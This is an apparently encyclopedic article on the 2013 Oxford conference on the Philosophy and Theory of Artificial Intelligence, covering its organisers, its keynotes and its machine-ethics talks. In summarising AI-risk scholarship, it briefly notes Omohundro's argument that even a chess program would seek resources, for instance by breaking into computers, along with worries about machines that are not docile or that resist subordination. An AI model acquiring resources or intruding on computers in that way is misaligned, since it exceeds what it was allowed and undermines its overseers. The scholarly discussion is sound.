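# PT-AI 2013: the Oxford conference on the Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence

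## The conference, its Oxford hosts and its proceedings

PT-AI 2013, the second conference in the series "Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence", was held at St Antony's College, Oxford, on 21 and 22 September 2013. Vincent C. Müller organised it. He was a professor of philosophy at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki and a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group that studied humanity's long-term prospects. Most of the talks dealt with long-standing questions about minds and machines, such as what computation is, whether thinking needs a body, and what a machine would need to be intelligent at all. A small part of the programme dealt with the ethics of AI, including a half-hour talk on a poll in which Müller and Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, had asked experts when machines might match human abilities.

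In the debate the poll belonged to, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to handle the broad range of tasks that people can, rather than one narrow task such as chess. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. One way of getting from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, in which a machine that is good at designing machines builds a better one, which builds a better one still, perhaps too fast for people to keep up. *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (Müller, 2014) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good's condition reflects the worry that the machine might not be docile. Some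 philosophers count uncontrolled superintelligence as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

### From Thessaloniki to Oxford

The series began in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Müller (2012), introducing the collected papers from that meeting in *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the field had lost its founding consensus. On the classical view, cognition is computation over representations, so any suitable computing system, natural or artificial, could have it, and AI and the study of the human mind are two aspects of the same project. By 2011 critics had attacked nearly every part of this view, including its assumptions that the computation is digital, that thinking needs representations, and that body and action matter little. Müller saw some researchers building on AI's technical successes and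 returning to the old goal of general intelligence. Others rejected representation and focused on the body and how it interacts with its surroundings. Still others started from neuroscience or located intelligence in systems larger than a single agent.

Risk was a minority interest there too, with three of the 30 papers in the 2011 book about the safety of very capable AI. Stuart Armstrong of FHI wrote one, on "oracle AI" (a system that only answers questions), and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote the other two. Other papers appeared in a special issue of the journal *Minds and Machines*. According to PT-AI's *Call for Papers* for 2013, the issue's contributors included Bostrom and Hubert Dreyfus, for decades the best-known philosophical critic of AI.

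The Oxford conference on AGI risk was a separate event, held between the two PT-AI conferences. "Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", or AGI-Impacts, met at St Anne's College on 10 and 11 December 2012. FHI ran it jointly with the annual conference of the AGI community, researchers who want to return to the field's original aim of human-level general intelligence. In its announcement, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), the Oxford Martin School asked how to predict the impact of superintelligent machines and whether the foundations could be laid for rigorous work on controlling them. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered a $1,000 prize for the best paper on AGI safety.

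Bostrom and Müller led the academic side. They accepted 11 of 39 submissions, and most of the roughly 150 people at the main AGI meeting attended. Nine papers appeared in a 2014 issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. Steve Omohundro argued that even a program with the harmless goal of winning at chess would have reason to acquire resources, for instance by breaking into computers, and he called for formal proofs that a system is safe. Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous predictions about AI and found them poor, especially the optimistic ones. Miles Brundage, who would speak at PT-AI the following year, argued that the nature of ethics itself seriously limits any attempt to give an AI a "machine ethics". András Kornai took nearly the opposite view, that an artificial agent with enough rationality and autonomy will necessarily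 come to understand what is moral. Anders Sandberg, another FHI fellow, asked whether a computer emulation of a laboratory animal's brain could suffer and whether it would have rights.

In his editorial to that issue, Müller argued that nobody sensible would board a plane with a 3% chance of crashing, so a 3% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction is enough to justify research. The argument only works if the risk is not negligible, and the poll was meant to find out whether experts thought so. Müller also acknowledged how little anyone had to go on. He pointed out that a superintelligence might have no goals at all, although most proposals for controlling one assume it would be an agent with goals, rather like a person. He feared that work of this kind could look "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy".

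A month before PT-AI 2013, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, chaired a panel on the same question before a much larger audience of AI researchers. The panel, "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?", was held at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Beijing. It took place on a Friday afternoon with no contributed talks to follow, and the hall was full. The other speakers were Henry Kautz, Sandberg, Sebastian Thrun (who had led work on Google's driverless car) and Joanna Bryson (an AI researcher at Bath). Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, recalls about 45 minutes of "intense but cordial" discussion, part of it over whether humanity ever faces existential threats. One panellist argued that disasters wipe out some group of people but never everyone, and Bryson replied that groups are getting bigger. Thrun was extremely optimistic. As Bryson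 remembers it, Russell wanted AI researchers to think hard and organise themselves as biologists had done over biological weapons, and to do better than the physicists. Her own, narrower recommendation was not to build machines that mind being subordinate.

She wrote her account from memory some weeks later, and says she was already forgetting details. Still, it shows that interest in the question was not confined to philosophers in Oxford. At PT-AI in September, Russell gave the opening keynote, Bryson chaired a session and co-authored a poster, and Sandberg chaired the session on morals.

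### Two days at St Antony's

PT-AI's *Programme* (2013) lists eight keynotes, which everyone could attend, and 34 half-hour contributed talks, which ran in two rooms at once.

| Time | Nissan Lecture Theatre | Pavilion Room | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday morning | Computing | Cognitive Science | 10 |
| Saturday evening | Information | Modelling | 6 |
| Sunday morning | Morals | Embodied Cognition | 8 |
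| Sunday afternoon | Intelligence & Reasoning | Embodied Cognition | 10 |

Russell opened on Saturday with a talk on what rationality can mean for a machine with limited computing power. Jean-Christophe Baillie of the French company Aldebaran Robotics followed with a talk on robots that learn as children do, and Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute discussed Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Theodore Berger of the University of Southern California described an implant meant to restore memory. On Sunday, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London spoke on consciousness and the frame problem, Michael Wheeler of Stirling on whether thinking can extend beyond the skull, and Luciano Floridi of Oxford on how people reshape their surroundings to suit machines. Daniel Dennett of Tufts closed the conference with a talk on what kind of computer a brain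 might be.

The contributed talks ranged just as widely, as the abstracts in the fuller version of PT-AI's *Programme* (2013) show. Aaron Sloman asked why computers, after "staggering advances" in theorem proving, still could not do the kind of geometric thinking that led people to Euclidean geometry. Mark Bishop and colleagues got populations of simple ant-like creatures to play the board game Hex, in reply to Douglas Hofstadter's fable of an anthill that can hold a conversation. Robin Zebrowski, in "The Machine Uprising Has Been Delayed (Again)", argued that if minds extend into the world around them, AI needs another major change of approach.

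The conference also listed 19 posters. Stuart Shieber of Harvard used his to defend the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. A standard objection is that a machine could pass without intelligence by storing a reply to every possible conversation up to some length. Shieber calculated how long a conversation such a machine could cover, given the age of the universe and the time signals take to travel. He argued that the objection fails because this limit is so short.

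AGI risk was a minor topic at the conference. PT-AI's home page lists 21 themes on which the organiser invited papers, and "super-intelligence" is the last. No session was devoted to it. The talk on the poll was at noon on Sunday in the "Morals" session, alongside talks on moral competence in robots, the order in which people weigh moral cases, and responsible innovation. At the same time, Carlos Herrera and Ricardo Sanz spoke in the other room on Heidegger and robots. Among the abstracts of the 34 talks, only the one for the poll mentions superintelligent AI and its possible risks. AGI itself came up slightly more often. David Davenport, for example, discussed the physicist David Deutsch's view that nobody will build an AGI without a philosophical breakthrough, but that view concerns whether and how AGI is possible, not its dangers.

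### The Future of Humanity Institute's part

FHI's connection with the conference ran mainly through Müller. In *PT-AI 2013*, an announcement to a logicians' mailing list, Müller (2013) signed himself as chair of the conference, professor at Anatolia College and James Martin Research Fellow at Oxford, with FHI's web address underneath. PhilEvents, an online calendar for philosophers, lists FHI and Oxford's Department of Philosophy as hosts in its entry *Philosophy & Theory of Artificial Intelligence*. Sandberg chaired "Morals", and Bostrom co-wrote the poll, which Müller presented. According to PT-AI's *Videos*, Kristian Rönn recorded the keynotes, and the recordings were posted on the YouTube channels of FHI and of EUCog, a European research network that Müller coordinated. Only Baillie's talk has no video.

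People from FHI also seem to have come to listen. The 104 names in PT-AI's *Registered Participants* (2013) include Bostrom, Armstrong, Sandberg, Toby Ord and Daniel Dewey, all of whom had helped with AGI-Impacts. The list also includes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had taken an interest in existential risk. It does not prove that any of them attended, or show what anyone discussed informally.

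The programme of PT-AI 2013 looks more like a continuation of the Thessaloniki meeting than an FHI event like AGI-Impacts. Eleven authors from the 2011 book returned with a keynote, a talk or a poster, and most of them worked on computation or cognition.

It is unclear who funded PT-AI 2013. Its home page has a "Sponsors" heading with no names in the text under it, whereas AGI-Impacts had two named sponsors, EUCog and an organisation called Saving Homo Sapiens. PT-AI's *Registration* page lists a fee of £110, or £55 for students and the unemployed, payable through the university's online shop. The fee included lunches and coffee, and would have raised £11,440 if all 104 people on the list had paid in full.

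The conference series has outlasted the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which closed on 16 April 2024 after nineteen years. By its own account, FHI met "increasing administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. In a short statement reproduced in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* (2024), the university called the closure a "difficult decision" and acknowledged the institute's contribution. FHI's closing page lists the Müller and Bostrom survey among its key papers on AI safety.

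PT-AI met in Leeds in 2017 and Gothenburg in 2021. By 2023 it had become "Philosophy of AI", or PhAI, under a Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence, and the Society's *Philosophy of AI Conference (PhAI 2023)* met that December in Erlangen, where Müller now works. PhAI's *Call for abstracts* for 2023 records 32 papers accepted from 181 submissions, or 18%, compared with a third in 2013. The latest conference, the Society's *6th Conference on "Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence" (PhAI 2025)*, was in Amsterdam on 23 and 24 October 2025. Large language models, which did not exist in 2013, are prominent in PhAI's *Book of Abstracts* (2025). One talk was about whether they have causal models of the world, and another was titled "ChatGPT is Still Bullshit". The site menu on PT-AI's *Press Section* already lists PhAI 2027.

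### From abstracts to book

Authors applied to PT-AI 2013 with an anonymous abstract of 600 to 1,000 words, due by 21 June 2013. At least two referees read each abstract, and they accepted 34 of the 103. According to Müller (2016), in the proceedings volume *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, authors then submitted full papers and openly read and discussed one another's work in a second round of review. This round also included papers by the keynote speakers and by people Müller had invited to write for the book.

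The proceedings were first planned for early 2014 but came out in June 2016, nearly three years after the talks. According to a July 2014 note on PT-AI's *Submission* page, reviewing was finished and the papers were already with Springer, the publisher. Müller's editorial note, dated 19 June 2015, puts the final submission more than a year and a half after the conference. Both can be right, because Springer carried out its own review and asked for more revisions.

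The proceedings have 33 chapters. Müller counts 27 submitted papers, plus three from invited speakers and three from other invited authors, and reports nine rejections in the second round. The programme and the table of contents give a slightly different breakdown: 26 of the 34 talks, three of the eight keynotes, three papers by authors who were not on the programme, and Müller's introduction. The two counts agree if his 27 includes the introduction. The nine rejections are harder to reconcile with the programme, because taking nine from 34 leaves 25, not 26. Some of the rejected papers may have been invited ones, which went through the same round. Speakers could also choose not to publish, so a talk missing from the proceedings was not necessarily rejected.

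Springer's page lists Müller's volume as number 376 in the Synthese Library series, which is the number to cite. The conference website and the uncorrected proof list it as 377.

The chapters fall into five parts:

- "Computing" opens with Russell and asks what computation is and how far it can explain or produce a mind. Tarek Besold and Robert Robere, for instance, argue that AI systems, being finite, should respect the limits that complexity theory sets on what a machine can work out in reasonable time.
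- "Information" is the shortest on chapters after the introduction, level with "Ethics" at four, and applies theories of information to meaning, cognition and creativity. Anderson de Araújo proposes a way to measure how informative a deduction is relative to a database that keeps changing.
- "Cognition and Reasoning", with twelve chapters, runs from Bringsjord on Leibniz and Watson to Mark Bickhard's attack on the idea that the brain works by prediction. The three outside authors, Gualtiero Piccinini, Nicholas Shea and Klaus Mainzer, are all here.
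- "Embodied Cognition" puts Baillie's chapter on robots next to five on what the body and its surroundings contribute to thought.
- "Ethics" consists of the four talks from the "Morals" session, with the survey by Müller and Bostrom moved to the end.

The last part fills 56 of the book's 572 pages, about a tenth, according to the page numbers in *2nd PT-AI 2013*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. The survey takes up 18 of those 56 pages.

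The book has no chapters for the keynotes by Berger, Shanahan, Wheeler, Floridi and Dennett, or for eight of the contributed talks. Those eight include Sloman's on geometry, Ron Chrisley's on robot consciousness and Brian Cantwell Smith's "Computation's Lost Promise", whose printed abstract consists of its title. Abstracts and videos of the five keynotes survive, and the programme also has slides for Shanahan, Wheeler and Floridi.

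## The keynote speakers on what intelligence requires

Stuart Russell opened PT-AI 2013 by asking what AI researchers should try to build. His answer was a bounded-optimal machine, meaning one that runs the best program it can run in its environment. In his abstract for Müller's programme, he proposed replacing perfect rationality with bounded optimality as the theoretical foundation of AI. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper by Russell and Subramanian, sets out the full argument and compares four possible meanings of "rational".

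### Russell on the best program for a machine

Perfect rationality is the usual standard in economics. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has perceived so far. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent need not know everything, but it must work out the best action instantly, which no real machine can do outside trivial environments. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, called perfect rationality "a nonstarter" as a goal for AI, since nobody can maximise utility even on a chessboard.

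A calculatively rational program eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started thinking, however long that takes. Much of classical AI aimed to build such programs and then looked for ways to speed them up. But a chess program of this kind may take 10^50 times too long to choose a move, so it would lose on time. An essay on Edge, an online magazine of scientific ideas, gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a decision is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds.

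An agent with metalevel rationality takes into account the time and computation that thinking requires, and picks the best combination of computations and action. When playing chess, for example, it does not waste time on replies that no sensible opponent would make. I. J. Good, who also described the intelligence explosion, called this "type II" rationality. But choosing what to think about also takes thought, and the choice is often harder than the original problem. Simple approximations, such as rules that limit how far ahead a chess program looks, work well in practice, but they are not guaranteed to be the best available.

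Russell's way out was to stop looking for the best action, or the best train of thought, and look for the best program. Designers choose programs, after all, and a finite machine can hold only finitely many. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, and so 2 to the power of about 67 million possible programs. Most of them do not play legal chess, but at least one must play tournament chess as well as any of the others. In symbols, the best program is

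l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(Agent(l, M), E, U)

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of all programs that M can run, and l is one of them. Agent(l, M) is the behaviour that results from running l on M, meaning what the agent does at each moment given everything it has perceived. Doing nothing while the program is still computing counts as behaviour. E is the environment, or a set of environments with a probability for each. U is the utility function, which scores the whole history of the environment. V is the score the behaviour earns in E, or the average score if there are several environments. "Argmax" means the program with the highest V, which is called l_opt. Perfect rationality uses the same V but takes the maximum over all conceivable behaviours, including those that no program on M could produce in time.

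An example shows how much depends on M. Suppose a right answer is worth 100 at the start and loses 10 every second, and a wrong answer is worth nothing. Program A takes one second and is right 60% of the time, while Program B takes five seconds and is right 90% of the time.

| | Original machine | Machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.6 × (100 − 10) = 54 | 0.6 × (100 − 5) = 57 |
| Program B | 0.9 × (100 − 50) = 45 | 0.9 × (100 − 25) = 67.5 |

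If these are the only two programs, A is bounded-optimal on the original machine and B on the faster one. B overtakes A when the machine is 1.3 times as fast as the original. In one model that Russell and Subramanian analyse, each second takes a fixed amount off the agent's score, whether or not its answer is right. A then scores 50 and B 40 on the original machine, while A scores 55 and B 65 on the faster one, so the order still reverses.

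When deadlines are unpredictable, running several procedures in turn can work better than running one. Russell and Subramanian's example is a machine that reads postcodes and must send each letter to a bin before the next letter arrives. If the machine runs a quick, rough procedure first and then slower, more accurate ones, it has an answer ready even if the next letter comes early. In their simulations, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single procedure when about six letters arrived per minute, with no extra computing power.

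The dependence on M is awkward for theory, because a proof about one computer may not hold for a newer one. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, say four, it does at least as well in the worst case as any rival does on the original machine. The same factor must work for all environments beyond a certain complexity. A program whose running time doubles with each item added to a task will usually lack this property if a rival's time grows only in proportion to the number of items, because no fixed speed-up can make up the difference. Computer scientists compare algorithms in much the same way, ignoring constant factors and looking at how running time grows.

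In his abstract, Russell also promised to review similar ideas from other fields. One such idea, from game theory, is that limits on computation can change what it is rational to do, not just how well an agent does it. Two perfectly rational players who know how many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma they will play must betray each other in every round, but if the players are instead simple machines with limited memory, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

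Bounded optimality always has a solution, but the agent's designer still has to find it. Russell and Subramanian proved their results only for very simple agents and expected the strict property to be hard to achieve for more complex ones. In effect, the definition moves the impossible computation from the agent to its designer, who has more time. The idea may also be too easy to satisfy when it is applied to people. Russell notes that many researchers now explain human errors as the output of a good program running on limited hardware, which one can show "if you make enough assumptions". If researchers can freely choose their assumptions about the hardware and the environment, almost any mistake could count as optimal.

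The definition also takes U as given. In the 1995 paper, U is external to the agent and its environment, and it defines the problem the designer has to solve. Russell did not discuss where U should come from in his Oxford abstract. This matters because a bounded-optimal machine with a badly chosen U would do the wrong thing very effectively. By 2017 Russell thought this was the main risk from advanced AI.

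### Dennett on unruly brains

Russell and Subramanian considered Daniel Dennett an ally. In the 1980s he had discussed how a philosophy department should choose its PhD students and concluded that the best procedure might be neither elegant nor illuminating. He made a similar point about brains in his closing keynote at PT-AI.

Dennett still championed the view that the brain is a computer, but "so different from any computer that you're used to". According to the transcript of his talk, *If brains are computers, what kind of computers are they?*, he thought that people who reject the view are usually picturing the wrong sort of computer, such as a word processor. He argued that the important difference is that the brain's parts compete, rather than that brains are made of protein or do many things at once.

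An ordinary computer has millions of very reliable, almost identical parts. Instructions come from the top, and every subroutine gets the power and processing time it needs. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who was building a room-sized computer from switches and solenoids as a hobby, had told Dennett that the hardest thing was making the parts enough alike. Neurons are not alike at all, and they descend from single-celled organisms that had looked after themselves for over a billion years. Dennett suggested that neurons are still small agents with their own interests. A neuron without work dies, so it searches for new connections.

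Dennett used this to explain why brains can reorganise themselves so readily. When the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich joined two of a monkey's fingers for a few weeks, the two areas of cortex that had represented them shrank to one, and the neurons this freed took on other functions. Such a brain has no central controller. Control comes from something like bargaining and building political coalitions, and cooperation is an occasional achievement. Dennett concludes in his abstract that the architectures AI researchers had designed so far were "too orderly, too bureaucratic, too efficient". In the talk he called them "Politburo architectures", a term he borrowed from the computer scientist Eric Baum.

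Dennett's argument does not show that AI needs new hardware. Readers of the transcript on the forum LessWrong objected that a programmer could write the competition into software and run it on ordinary chips. Dennett's own comparison to a stock exchange supports this objection. He described the exchange as a competitive computation and expected computers to take it over completely, so selfish agents would be competing on hardware made of uniform parts. Another reader pointed out that evolution also produces orderly, modular designs. A single mutation can give a fly legs where its antennae should be, which suggests that evolution reuses whole components much as engineers do.

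Dennett thought that the hardware might matter because of an argument by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Deacon had argued that AI researchers will end up with the wrong architecture because they put off problems such as getting energy and self-repair. Dennett told the audience that he did not agree with Deacon's book but thought its arguments were new and worth taking seriously. He did not show that a machine with a power cable must be less intelligent, so this part of his case remains a conjecture.

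The last part of the talk was about how a crowd of clueless neurons could produce an architect like Gaudí. Dennett's answer was culture. Words and other "memes", units of culture that spread by copying, settle in a brain and give it tools for thinking. He speculated that some neurons had gone "feral", regaining some of their ancestors' independence, because this suited the memes competing for influence. *Has Dennett Undercut His Own Position* (2015), a blog post about the talk, argues that this is incoherent. Dennett had compared words to small computer programs, but a program needs a machine that interprets it correctly, and there is no obvious way for unruly neurons in different heads to arrive at the same idea of what a word is. Dennett's closing point partly answers this. He had the audience repeat "Mundify the epigastrium", which they did perfectly without knowing what it meant. Because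 speech consists of a small set of standard sounds, people can copy words exactly before they agree on their meaning.

### Shanahan, Ransom and the frame problem

Murray Shanahan's keynote that morning was about consciousness and the frame problem. The problem's name comes from a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted a program to work out what an action changes without listing everything the action leaves unchanged. Logicians now have good solutions to that problem, but philosophers use the name for a broader one. On Imperial College London's *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind* page, Shanahan asks how people can apparently draw on everything they know and pick out what is relevant to a situation, when the mind's computing resources are limited.

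His answer builds on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, explains the theory with the example of remembering a name. Once he recalls the name "Zhuangzi", he can say it, type it, reason from it or picture the man. According to the theory, the name is in the workspace because many mental processes can now use it, and this availability makes the thought conscious.

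Shanahan and Baars, in *Applying Global Workspace Theory to the Frame Problem*, turned this into an account of relevance in which knowledge is spread over a very large number of processes running at once. If the smell of smoke reaches the workspace, the processes that hold knowledge about ovens, exits and sleeping children all receive it together, and each can respond if it has something relevant to contribute. No central process has to search through everything the person knows. In Oxford, Shanahan put the same idea in terms of integration, arguing that a brain is in a conscious state when the whole influences its many parts and combines the influence of them all. In this state, processes can form coalitions in any combination, including ones that have never occurred before.

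This is a plausible account of how a mind could avoid exhaustive search. The link with consciousness is weaker, and Shanahan and Baars called their conclusion about it tentative. Someone who rejects global workspace theory as a theory of consciousness could still accept it as a design for handling relevance.

Dennett was sympathetic and gave his own version that evening. He argued that words and other memes compete for influence, using coalitions of neurons, and that the relevant ones tend to win without anything in the brain having to understand why.

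Another popular idea was that people use their emotions to judge what is relevant. In *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, a contributed talk that became a chapter of the proceedings, Ransom argued that emotions cannot do the hardest part of this. She relied on Michael Wheeler's distinction between two problems. In the intracontext problem, an agent already knows what sort of situation it is in and has to decide which actions and consequences to consider. In the intercontext problem, it has to work out what sort of situation it is in. Being out of milk at home matters to someone at the supermarket, but not if there is an earthquake while she is there.

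Ransom argued mainly against the neurologist Antonio Damasio's hypothesis that feelings mark options as good or bad. Damasio had studied patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobes who could reason well but made terrible decisions about their own lives. He proposed that they could no longer call up these markers. Ransom objected that the feeling itself depends on the context. A knife is welcome to someone making supper and frightening in the hands of an attacker, so a person must know which situation she is in before the right feeling can guide her.

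She considered an obvious exception, a rabbit that runs when it sees a hawk, whatever it was doing before. But few things are as consistently bad for people as hawks are for rabbits, and the frame problem is about flexible intelligence, not reflexes.

Ransom allowed that emotions help within a known context by quickly ruling out some options and showing when to stop thinking. But they don't rule out every option that people ignore. Most people never consider taking a helicopter to work because they can't afford it, not because they would dislike it. Damasio's patients, who supposedly lack the markers, also do well on moral and practical problems in the laboratory when their own lives are not involved. Ransom concluded that emotions are one rule of thumb among several and are unlikely to help much in building a generally intelligent machine.

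Ransom's argument against any role for emotions across contexts is a little too quick. She reasons that something else must identify the context, which would leave emotion with nothing to do. She shows that emotion cannot come first, but it could still help if the two corrected each other. A rough guess about the situation could produce unease, which could then prompt a better guess.

If her argument succeeds, it may apply to more than emotions. *Is There a Place for Emotions in Solutions to the Frame Problem?*, a later paper, concludes that anything that depends on context can play at most a trivial part in a solution. Shanahan's processes would seem to face the same difficulty, since each has to judge whether what it knows is relevant now. His best reply is probably that the workspace broadcasts the context along with everything else, but then he needs to explain how the right context got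 there. Philosophers have not settled the matter. *The frame problem between cognition, emotions, and decision-making* (2026) returns to Ransom's question and examines how far emotions can help with relevance by making things stand out.

### Bodies, logics and surroundings

Wheeler's keynote was on extended cognition, the hypothesis that some thinking takes place partly outside the head. On this view, when someone does a long sum on paper, the marks on the page can be part of the thinking as well as an aid to it. Wheeler argued in his abstract that AI cannot show directly whether the hypothesis is true, but it can help philosophers say what makes a process cognitive. They need to know that before they can decide whether the marks count as thinking. If this strategy fails, he thought, the hypothesis would be at most a useful source of ideas for AI researchers who already know how much thinking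 depends on its surroundings.

Luciano Floridi also discussed surroundings, but he focused on how people change them. In robotics, an "envelope" is the space that a robot can reach. Floridi argued that digital technologies, from GPS to smartphone apps, are turning more and more of the world into an envelope in which machines can work. A machine there needs less intelligence, because people have already removed much of what would confuse it. Ransom's hard problem hardly arises where the context never changes. Russell and Subramanian had mentioned a similar proposal to restrict environments until a slow, calculatively rational program is good enough. They preferred to improve the program, but Floridi's point was that the world is changing whichever approach theorists prefer.

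Jean-Christophe Baillie wanted robots that could learn about the world as it is. He spoke about the grounding problem, which is how a machine's symbols come to mean anything to the machine. Developmental robotics tackles it by drawing on what psychologists know about how children learn, including from other people. Aldebaran was setting up a private laboratory for this work, with the long-term goal of robots that acquire language for themselves. Dennett, in his talk, cited research by Deb Roy suggesting that a child hears a word only five or six times before trying to say it, which gives an idea of what such a robot would have to match.

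Selmer Bringsjord also started from language, but he relied on logic. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he complained that chess was too easy a test of the human mind. Watson's victory at *Jeopardy!* in 2011 impressed him more, and by 2013 his team was working with IBM to make Watson smarter. He proposed placing such systems in a hierarchy of formal logics, which are languages with exact rules of inference. Logics higher in the hierarchy can express more than those below. Some of them describe how the original Watson worked, and he thought the whole hierarchy could help predict how people and increasingly intelligent machines will interact. He credited Leibniz with the hope of a logic that would cover all of human thought. From Russell's point of view, the difficulty is that a logic determines which conclusions follow but not how long a machine will take to reach them.

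Theodore Berger's keynote was the only one about repairing a human brain. His group, which drew on several American universities and one in Hong Kong, was developing a microchip to replace part of the hippocampus, a region that people need for long-term memory and that epilepsy, strokes and Alzheimer's disease can damage. The researchers first record how the neurons respond as a memory forms. They then look for a mathematical model that predicts the hippocampus's response to any event, build the model into a chip, and connect the chip to the surrounding tissue with electrodes that carry signals both ways. In his keynote the next day, Dennett described neurons as unruly, whereas Berger's project used regular, reliable electronics to do their work. The two keynotes are compatible if a chip only has to reproduce the signals that one part of the brain sends to the rest. Berger's project did not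 depend on whether a whole brain of such chips would keep the flexibility that Dennett cared about.

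## Machine ethics and the superintelligence debate at the conference

The "Morals" session opened with Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts University. He expected autonomous robots to soon work in fields from healthcare to combat, so he argued that researchers needed to build moral abilities deep into a robot's control architecture, the software that turns its perceptions into actions.

### Moral judgement in machines

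Scheutz starts his PT-AI abstract from the premise that any everyday decision can become a moral dilemma in which every option, including doing nothing, might harm someone. For example, a care robot may be bringing a patient his lunch when another patient collapses in the corridor. Continuing may harm her, but stopping may harm the first patient if he is diabetic and has already taken his insulin. No designer would have listed bringing lunch as a moral task in advance, because it was harmless until the circumstances changed.

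The premise that a decision can become a dilemma is plausible, but it doesn't establish as much as Scheutz wants, because it leaves open how often this will happen. A hospital could keep its robots away from places where emergencies are likely, or have them stop and call a nurse. Stopping will sometimes do harm, but it may still be the best policy for a machine with poor judgement.

It also doesn't follow that moral competence has to run through the whole architecture. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed giving combat robots a separate "ethical governor" that checks each planned action against a set of rules and blocks the forbidden ones. Scheutz's better argument is that such a governor can only block actions, which doesn't help when every option is bad. The robot must also notice that lunch has turned into an emergency before it can apply the right rule. This is the problem of recognising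 a new context, which Ransom discussed in the other room an hour later.

In *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, Malle and Scheutz (2014) divided moral competence into four parts: a system of norms and the language to talk about them, moral cognition and affect, moral decision and action, and moral communication. Communication matters because a robot in a real dilemma may harm someone whatever it does, and people will want to know why it acted as it did. Three years later, Scheutz (2017) wrote in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* that cognitive architectures still lacked even a rudimentary ability to judge situations by moral principles and act on the result.

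Marcello Guarini and Jordan Benko were more interested in how people make moral judgements, and in one way those judgements go wrong. People often judge a moral case differently depending on which cases they heard first. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order of the cases also swayed professional philosophers. This looks like a plain failure of intelligence, because the facts are the same in either order.

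In *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*, Guarini and Benko (2016) asked whether the mechanism behind order effects might also have benefits. They compared two artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units. Both classified moral situations, but only one was subject to order effects. That network learned better and coped better with noise, meaning errors or distortions in its input.

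Guarini described an earlier network in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013). It processes a case one phrase at a time, starting with who acted and whether they killed someone or allowed someone to die, followed by the motives and consequences. After each phrase, the network copies the activity of its 24 "hidden" units, which lie between input and output, into 24 "context" units that serve as working memory. It processes the next phrase together with that memory, so the same phrases in a different order can leave the network in a different state. The desired output is 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one.

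Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. Training worked much better when he gave the network a verdict on each part of a case as it came in, instead of waiting until the end. For example, "Jill kills Jack" might be labelled impermissible until the next part of the case adds that she acted in self-defence. Some networks could not learn the task without these intermediate verdicts.

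The network also picked up a similarity that Guarini had not taught it. He had trained it to permit letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, and to forbid killing for the same purpose. Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion compares two such cases, one in which a woman is pregnant after rape and one in which a kidnapped person wakes up connected to a violinist who will die without the use of her kidneys. The network gave opposite verdicts on the two kinds of case, but Guarini found that, by one measure of distance between its internal states, the forbidden killing was closer to the permitted cases than to the other forbidden ones. He thought this might explain how people can see two cases as alike before they agree that both deserve the same verdict.

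Guarini took this to support a middle position in a dispute about moral rules. Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, holds that people can find the right answer to a moral question without rules, while generalists think they need them. Guarini's compromise was that a rule such as "killing is wrong" always counts against an action, but by an amount that varies, and other considerations can outweigh it. Order effects are evidence against the simplest version of this idea, in which a judge only adds up fixed reasons for and against, because a sum is the same in any order.

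Guarini and Benko's comparison supports the modest conclusion that a design with this flaw can have compensating advantages. It does not show that the flaw and the advantages are inseparable, since someone might build a third network that learns as well and is unaffected by order. Still, they built a rival network without the flaw and compared the two, rather than assuming that the flaw was necessary for something useful. Russell complained that people who explain away human errors often fail to make such a comparison. Whether the advantages justify the flaw depends on how the design is used. An order effect that is tolerable in a model of human thought would be alarming in Scheutz's care robot, which might make a different choice depending on which patient it detected first.

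### Responsible research and "big ethics"

Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, focused on the conduct of the people who build AI rather than that of the machines. He wanted AI researchers to learn from "responsible innovation", a field that had studied how to steer research in areas such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and geoengineering. He thought the many studies of particular AI applications had been done case by case and gave little guidance to anyone working on something else.

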